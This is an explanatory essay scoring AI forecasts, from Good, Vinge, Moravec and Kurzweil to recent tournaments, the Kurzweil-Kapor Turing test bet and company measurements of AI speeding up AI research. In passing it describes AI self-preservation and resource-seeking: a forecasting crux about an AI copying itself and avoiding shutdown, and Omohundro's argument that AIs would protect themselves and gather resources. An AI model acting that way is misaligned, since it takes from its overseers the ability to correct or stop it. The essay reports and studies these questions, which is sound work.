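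Even scholars who work together to resolve a dispute often fail. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had carried out studies with their opponents. About 34 percent of the answers described some change of belief and 24 percent described none. In the other 41 percent, the researchers said in various ways that it was complicated.

### Sceptics and worried experts

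In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a far larger comparison. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

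The institute ran a smaller follow-up study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024. It chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, while the 11 worried participants were all specialists. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

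The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Some of this change was unrelated to the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

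The organisers also asked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected, on average, to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups expected almost all of their disagreement to last beyond the 2020s.

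The two groups' forecasts were closer over a much longer period. When asked about the next thousand years, and about outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about speed. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants trusted such arguments more, and thought of what had happened to large animals when humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had divided along similar lines in 2008.

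These estimates reflect opinion in the spring of 2023, weeks after GPT-4 appeared, and the study was too small to represent sceptics or specialists in general.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to AI's actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

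| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes are not independent, because the same improvements in language models probably caused them all. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' picture of AI. The ratio is only between 2 and 4 if the outcomes count as a single observation.

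On questions in their own fields, the specialists and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. People who expect every technology to advance quickly would do relatively well on AI and badly on hydrogen, so the AI results alone do not prove that the specialists understood AI better.

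Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual but still did not beat the trend rule. This gives some support to Kurzweil's method over periods of two or three years, but it cannot show that a trend would continue once machines do the research.

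The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-term views deserved more trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent.

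### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, checked forecasts against progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He compared superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

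| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
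| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above those of most people on the same panel. The largest error was about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the seven famous Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

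Todd traced his earlier errors to two causes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems. Both were errors in extrapolation, and he corrected them without a new theory of intelligence.

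Todd was scoring informally, partly from his own forecasts, and the many tests of ability overlap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose forecasts were more accurate. Its median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey's forecasts were too low by about 13 points on a test of computer use and by 20 points on Cybench, a hacking test. These errors are also in the direction Todd describes, but they are much smaller than the ones he found for 2026.

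Yudkowsky would expect a feedback loop to produce faster progress than forecast, but a follower of Kurzweil could say that the forecasters had underestimated how steep the trend was. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to show that AI's own contribution to research is making the trend steeper. But not everything moved faster than forecast, since Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. As More insisted in 1998, how fast machines gain ability and how fast the world changes in response are separate questions.

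## The dated forecasts, scored to December 2026

Most of the forecasts Todd scored were only a year or two old and included numbers. The early Singularity writers looked decades ahead, usually without giving probabilities, and mixed their forecasts with targets and with promises that depended on funding no one had offered. The table labels each entry as a forecast, a target or a conditional promise. Moravec's first entry comes from Vinge, who reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with it. The wording on the Turing test comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

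| Writer and year | Statement | Kind | What would count as success | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Science develops "explosively" in 1978 | Forecast, offered as a guess | Machines design better machines, and science speeds up enormously | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | Forecast | A machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity by the end of 2000 | Missed |
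| Moravec, as of 1992 | "ten to forty years away from hardware parity" | Forecast | A computer as powerful as a brain between 2002 and 2032 | Met, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Forecast | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives within the window | Open for four more years |
| Vinge, 1993 | If machines cannot think, hardware progress begins to level off in "the early '00s" | Conditional | Computers stop improving at their old pace | Computing per dollar kept improving |
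| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in the 2020s | Forecast | A cheap machine does about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second | Roughly met by graphics cards |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | AI with more than human scientific ability within five years | Conditional on a huge team and a brain's worth of computing | Such an AI, if someone pays for the project | Never tested |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Well over 200 separate statements about 2009 and 2019 | Forecasts | Each is true in its year | Mixed for 2009, mostly false for 2019 |
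| Yudkowsky, 2000 | The Singularity by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | The project finishes on time | Target missed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One human brain's worth of computing for $1,000 in 2023 | Forecast | $1,000 buys 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second | Missed; it bought roughly a hundredth of that |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | The Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | Forecast | Smarter-than-human intelligence by the end of 2020 | Missed |
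| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s" | Forecast | A pass under strict rules by the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Forecast | A profound transformation of human abilities | Open |
| Goertzel, 2006 | A good Singularity within ten years | Conditional on a very serious effort | The same, by 2016, if people make the effort | Never tested |

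Good's and Yudkowsky's ordinary forecasts were plainly wrong. The two promises that depended on money and effort are not refuted just because 2003 and 2016 have passed, but they don't count as successes either.

Moravec's hardware forecast is scored as correct and Kurzweil's as wrong, although both men were forecasting the same chips. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's operations per second was 200 times Moravec's, so a graphics card that matches Moravec's estimate falls far short of Kurzweil's. Someone who distrusts both estimates would say only that computing became much cheaper, as both men expected.

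Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, though Good had thought it probably would. AI now beats the best people at some kinds of intellectual work but not nearly all, so the 2030 part of the forecast is still undecided.

### Scoring an open window

Evidence about a forecast like Vinge's builds up before the window closes. Suppose forecaster A spreads 90 percent of their probability evenly over 2005 to 2030, or about 3.5 percent per year, and forecaster B spreads 90 percent evenly over 2000 to 2100, or about 0.9 percent per year. Both put the remaining 10 percent on later years.

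| Observation | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2026 | 24% | 76% | About 3 to 1 for B |
| Arrival in 2029 | 3.5% | 0.9% | About 4 to 1 for A |
| Arrival after 2030 | 10% | 72% | About 7 to 1 for B |

Someone who began with even odds between the two models should now give A's about 24 percent. An arrival in 2029 would raise that to about 80 percent, and no arrival by the end of 2030 would lower it to about 12 percent. The ratios in the last two rows already include the wait up to 2026, so multiplying them by the first row's ratio would count that wait twice. A should now put the chance of arrival in the remaining four years at 58 percent, and B should put it at about 5 percent.

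If the event happens in 2029, A beats B by only 4 to 1, because A's probability is spread over 26 years. A forecast that put 50 percent on 2029 alone would beat B by about 56 to 1 if the event happened that year, and lose to B by about 2 to 1 if it did not. Several of these writers named a single year without giving a probability, so readers cannot work out either ratio for them.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

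In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a much larger set of forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the year that reached 50 percent for a forecast with probabilities. The resulting dates often differed by fifty years.

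Reducing a range to its midpoint makes forecasts comparable but discards a lot of information. Vinge's range, for example, becomes 2017, which is long past, even though the range itself has not ended.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke is mostly unfair.

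The other joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, fits the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). Vinge's midpoint, 24 years after 1993, falls in the same band. This cluster alone does not show that the date keeps receding, because if everybody had always predicted 2030, those writing between 2005 and 2014 would also have put AI 16 to 25 years away. Better evidence comes from 15 predictions that had already failed, mostly from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. These seemed to put AI about as far ahead as the others did, but 15 is a small sample.

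The most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. The comparison therefore counted an expert who used a model as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

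Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but people who were trying to build general AI, as Goertzel was, gave dates in the near band twice as often as other AI researchers. That could be because they understood the problem better or because the work attracted people who expected success within their careers, and the percentages fit both explanations.

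The correction does not affect the paper's theoretical argument. Studies of expertise find that people judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting the first human-level AI had either advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning lots of work and money, from progress by insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take. A hardware trend is a good guide to the date of AI only if the remaining work is also grind, and they found that forecasters who relied on Moore's law often did not argue that it was.

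### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), the method was to take a few predictions and examine each closely, asking how believable it should have seemed at the time. (The paper repeats the finding about experts, since Grace had not yet caught the error.)

The most believable forecast was in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers were as well qualified as anyone alive, but they expected rapid progress and were wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in 1965, was right about much of it, including how badly computers of the time would cope with ambiguous language. But he went too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers. Readers in 1965 who went by credentials would have trusted the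 wrong people, but trusting outsiders in general would have been no better, since most outsiders are wrong.

John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave exactly as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind this argument, although the argument itself seems impossible to test because it puts no limit on what machines can do. They judged that two had come true, including one that AI built from hand-written symbols with suggestive names would fail. They thought it too early to judge the third, that a project using brain-like components would have better prospects than one that only copies what the mind does. It is still hard to judge, because today's neural networks loosely resemble brains in structure but are programs running on ordinary digital chips, and Searle's argument was aimed at programs.

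In a 2008 paper on "AI drives", Steve Omohundro argued that an AI built for almost any purpose, even playing chess, would try to protect itself and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that an AI could behave this way, and weaker support for the claim that it very probably would. They valued the paper more as a warning than as a forecast.

For Kurzweil, the fifth case, they used a test of their own, in which they imagined that history had gone slightly differently and asked whether the forecaster's law would still hold. An extra asteroid impact could have delayed the evolution of complex life by many millions of years, or the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. Either would have broken Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which puts evolution and technology on one long curve. Moore's law passed, because they could think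 of few ways that a technological society with working markets could have failed to follow it. Hanson's growth modes did badly for the same reason as Kurzweil's law. The test depends on the tester's own opinions about history, so it can reveal a hidden assumption but cannot show that it is false.

### How others scored Kurzweil, and how he scored himself

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in detail, which makes him the only member of the group with a long list of forecasts to check. Armstrong recounts in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that he first graded ten randomly chosen predictions for 2009 himself. He found five more or less true and four more or less false, and could not classify the last. He then split the whole 2009 chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who graded them in random order on a five-point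 scale from "true" to "false". Each volunteer graded at least ten, and one, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172.

The volunteers were generous about dates, accepting anything true by 2011, but they had to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999. A second group, on the website Youtopia, graded the predictions separately and more harshly. Armstrong and colleagues gave this group's results less weight because nobody had randomised the order.

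In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers returned grades. This time the rules were stricter about dates, and a prediction did not have to be useful to count as true. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true. Volunteers were to ignore changes caused by COVID-19.

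| Who graded | Year described | Statements | Grades given | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own reviews | 2009 | 108 | 108 | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil's own reviews | 2009 | 147 | 147 | 86% | 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 531 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 65% |

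The missing percentages are "cannot decide". Kurzweil added that even the predictions his reviews had counted as wrong "were not all wrong".

Part of the gap comes from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which scores one out of two. Someone who reads the passage as a single prediction would score it zero out of one. Similarly, a false statement followed by three that depend on it might count as one miss or four.

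But splitting the predictions into more statements cannot explain the whole gap. If a compound statement is true, all its parts are true, so splitting it never turns a hit into a miss. Suppose Kurzweil's 108 statements and Armstrong's 172 cover the same passages, and all 64 extra statements come from splitting the six that Kurzweil did not count as hits, with every part false. His 102 hits would still be 59 percent of 172, well above the 42 percent that the volunteers found. So Kurzweil and the volunteers must have disagreed about whether many of the same things had happened.

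Readers of the results suggested several reasons why Kurzweil and the volunteers graded his predictions differently. Kurzweil may call a technology common once people can buy it, while others may wait until they are no longer surprised to see it. He also seems to have meant something unusual by "computer", since he counted the separate processors inside one machine. The volunteers may not have known how far some technologies had spread, and Kurzweil had an obvious stake in the result. Nobody has re-graded a sample with agreed definitions, so it is unclear how much each reason matters.

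The decline from 42 percent to 24 percent is partly real and partly due to the tighter rules. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements about 2019, and marked all five false. The predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. In about 2020, one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought the hardware predictions on the same list had fared worst, since nobody was making chips from carbon nanotubes. Several software predictions, such as automatic transcription and translation of conversations, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had also expected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" to be in wide use. Only neural networks were, but the commenter thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed both.

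Some readers proposed that the technologies Kurzweil predicts do arrive, but either about ten years late or after twice as long as he expected. Most of his statements about 2019 would then be true in 2029 under the first theory, or in 2039 under the second. But most of the statements will stay true once they become true, so the score will rise under almost any theory in which technology keeps advancing. The ten-year theory would gain real support only if the score climbed steeply just before 2029.

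Armstrong and colleagues called 42 percent impressive for statements that specific, but concluded that Kurzweil's model deserved more attention than his judgement, because he seemed to learn so little from his misses. The figure has two problems that nobody can correct for precisely. Many of the 172 statements are about cheaper, smaller computers, so they amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. There is also no baseline, and the best one would be what other people in 1999 thought of the same predictions before they knew the answers. One commenter remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right, and promised to look for the copy.

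### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has much clearer rules. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test." According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake, and the winner chooses a charity to receive it. The Long Now Foundation holds the bet. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure:

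1. A committee of three, made up of Kurzweil, Kapor and someone neutral (or their stand-ins), picks three human judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
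4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029, so "by 2029" includes the whole of that year. A session must have at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

Even a perfect imitation of a person could fail a trial at the fourth step. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, its rank would be a matter of luck, and it would finish in the top two of four half the time without ties and somewhat more often with them. In practice, Kurzweil needs either several attempts or a machine that seems at least slightly more human than people do.

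Such machines may already exist for short conversations. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which a judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, then chose which was the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first two experiments had 284 participants and five-minute conversations, and a third had 205 participants and fifteen-minute conversations. Some of the AIs were told to play an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture.

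| AI | Minutes | Judged human with the persona | Judged human without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 5 | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 59% | |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 15 | 56% | |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 5 | | 23% |

A rate above 50 percent means that judges picked the machine over the real person more than half the time. In 1950, Turing predicted that a machine would fool about 30 percent of judges by 2000.

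These results do not settle the bet. The conversations lasted minutes instead of two hours, and the judges were students and paid volunteers who mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. A committee trying to catch a machine would presumably choose more demanding judges. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one of their participants mistook the AI for a person. The researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature. But they tested GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so their result is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

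*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) examined 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments and found no simple tendency for longer exchanges to make the AI easier to spot. But the data included few of the longest exchanges, and even those were far shorter than a two-hour interview, so the result leaves open whether two hours would expose the machine. Human judges were right only 40 percent of the time against AIs with the persona. GPTZero, a commercial detection program, picked the right conversation in 89 percent of all the pairs. Such a program would not help Kapor, because the rules bar judges from having machine-enhanced intelligence or even using an outside computer.

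There is no public report of an official session or a settlement, so the bet is still open. Kurzweil can call for a session at any time if he pays for it. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, using these rules, and 525 forecasters have put the chance at 85 percent.

Kurzweil has judged this forecast strictly so far. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed victory fifteen years early. Instead he talked to the program, published the unimpressive transcript and predicted a long run of dubious claims. He had been more generous with his 2009 predictions, giving himself 94 percent, but this forecast had written rules and an opponent.

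### Vague words, remembered hits and lucky dates

Rules that specific should keep any argument about whether Kurzweil was right short, but most of the other forecasts lack them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains that his predictions are hard to score, and the Singularity is the hardest of all. In 2045 a follower could call almost any dramatic change the promised transformation, and a sceptic could call the same change ordinary progress. Vinge's "greater-than-human intelligence" is also hard to score. Readers might disagree about whether it includes an AI that outdoes every mathematician but cannot run a small business, and they would then give arrival dates years apart.

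Long lists of forecasts also make selective memory easier. If the volunteers' percentages apply to the list as a whole, Kurzweil made about 72 successful predictions for 2009 and about 79 unsuccessful ones, so admirers and critics can each cite dozens of examples. Admirers like to recall his forecast from the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, a year later than it did. Good's remark about artificial neural circuitry now gets more attention than his guess of 1978. Assessors can avoid this selectivity by fixing the list before they look at the results, as Armstrong did with his 172 statements.

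A forecast can also come true for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's model. Kurzweil expected most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. This did not happen until 2020, when the pandemic closed schools, and it lasted only for a while. Without Armstrong's instruction to ignore COVID-19, anyone grading the list a year late would have marked the forecast correct.

The bet may end the same way. Kurzweil argued that computers would pass the test because researchers would have reverse-engineered the brain. The systems that now fool judges instead learned from enormous amounts of text. If one of them wins him the bet in 2029, it will support his view that steadily cheaper computing would make such machines possible, but not his account of where the software would come from. The win should then add less credibility to his date for the Singularity than a correct forecast normally would, because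 he expected people to merge with machines after 2029 using the same detailed knowledge of the brain.

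## How the rival accounts compare with the AI that was built

A forecaster can get the date right and the cause wrong, so the causal claims need to be checked separately. Enough AI now exists to check claims about the route to AI, who would build it and, less firmly, how fast it would advance.

### The route

Companies now build their leading AI systems in two stages. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts a large neural network (a mesh of simple units joined by adjustable numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text, using an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the program strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code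 and be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers write the training procedure but do not specify by hand what the network learns.

Yudkowsky's account of seed AI fits poorly with the AI that was built. He expected a small team to design a mind whose parts they understood, and that mind to improve itself by rewriting its own code. A trained network's abilities lie in billions of numbers that neither its builders nor the network can read as code.

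Kurzweil's account was nearly as inaccurate. Neural networks are loosely inspired by the brain, but to build them nobody had to scan a brain or work out what each region does. Kurzweil's route required people to first understand a great deal about brains, and Yudkowsky's a great deal about intelligence in general. Training required much less understanding, because engineers only needed a procedure that kept improving the network, and they could find one largely by trial and error.

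Nobody has uploaded a human mind, a route Hanson took seriously, and nobody has become superhuman by merging with a machine, which More thought most likely. Vinge named AI as one of four possible routes, but the list was so broad that he deserves little credit for it. He deserves more for suggesting in 1998 that success with nondeterministic, biological methods would be a sign that the Singularity was approaching. Training starts from random numbers and keeps the changes that work, which is more like breeding than design. That sign could easily have failed to appear, so its appearance is fairly strong evidence against Vinge's main alternative, a future in which nobody learns to use powerful hardware well.

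The AI that was built supports Moravec's and Kurzweil's emphasis on computing power. At Kurzweil's 2001 figure of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a brain performs about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in thirty years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about as many operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The match is partly luck, since Moravec's figure for the brain gives a total 200 times smaller. But nothing built since supports Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that a cluster of ordinary computers would be enough.

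Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number, began to increase about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A change of method, as well as hardware, seems to have altered the pace, although Moravec had argued that programs improve about as fast as researchers' machines do.

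The success of reinforcement learning also supports Hibbard's account. In his 2003 critique, he objected that Yudkowsky modelled intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities by formal rules. He thought reasoning "must be grounded in learning and emerges from it", because a mind has to solve the credit assignment problem, working out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward. Reasoning models acquired much of their skill by solving that problem. Hibbard was less accurate in holding that symbols need grounding in sensory experience, since the first systems to reason well in words had learned mostly from text.

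### The builders

Hibbard did best on who would build powerful AI. He correctly expected wealthy organisations to own it, but he underestimated the price. He thought it would run on computers costing $5 billion in 2003 money, or about $9 billion today. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, whose computers draw an estimated 946 megawatts. Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing run from roughly $35 billion to $60 billion, so a site of that size costs about four to six times Hibbard's figure, adjusted for inflation.

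He also wrote that the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Companies now run chatbots that talk to people on that scale, but it is too early to say that the main danger comes from such relationships.

Yudkowsky's account, in which a small private team builds the AI, fares very badly on this question. Rogers was right that competitors would appear quickly but wrong that AI would be cheap to build. Hanson was right that the leaders would find it hard to get far ahead. According to a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and for a while set the pace for the industry, then Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025 and it caught up.

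That is good evidence that a company can double its speed without leaving its rivals behind. It is weaker evidence about the 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky expected a runaway lead only after an AI could do most of the work of improving itself.

The owners have been somewhat more willing to accept limits than Hibbard feared. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that governments should require it and its competitors to publicly track AI's progress in improving itself. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each company would commit not to train models past a certain strength until it could understand and monitor them well enough. Asking for a rule is much easier than obeying one, so this is only slight evidence against Hibbard's view that a public movement would have to force the owners to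 accept limits.

OpenAI also published data on the effects of restricting its own work. In August 2026 it tightened security around its Astra models because early evidence suggested they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power going to Astra in one group of training workloads fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had lost. Kurzweil once compared such obstacles to stones in a river. The comparison fits total computing use, which barely changed, but the restriction did slow work on Astra that week.

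### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies now publish figures on how much machines contribute to their own improvement, which nobody could measure at the time of the 1998 discussion. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers the work of its coding agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an estimate of the share of the company's research done by AI. The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures below come from summaries in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

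| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents finish without help | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October | Researchers changed which tasks they delegated |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October | The same |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that its model Claude leads, weighted by human working time | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August | Claude supplies some of the ratings |
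| Anthropic | Yearly gain on an index of well-defined tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast since then | The public cannot see most of the key evidence |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI's success rate measures something different, because it covers only the tasks researchers delegated. Both companies also report how busy their agents are. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's October figure was 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, but an agent can work a whole day without producing anything useful.

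The agents' abilities are very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that OpenAI's agents fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In September, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement, although one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

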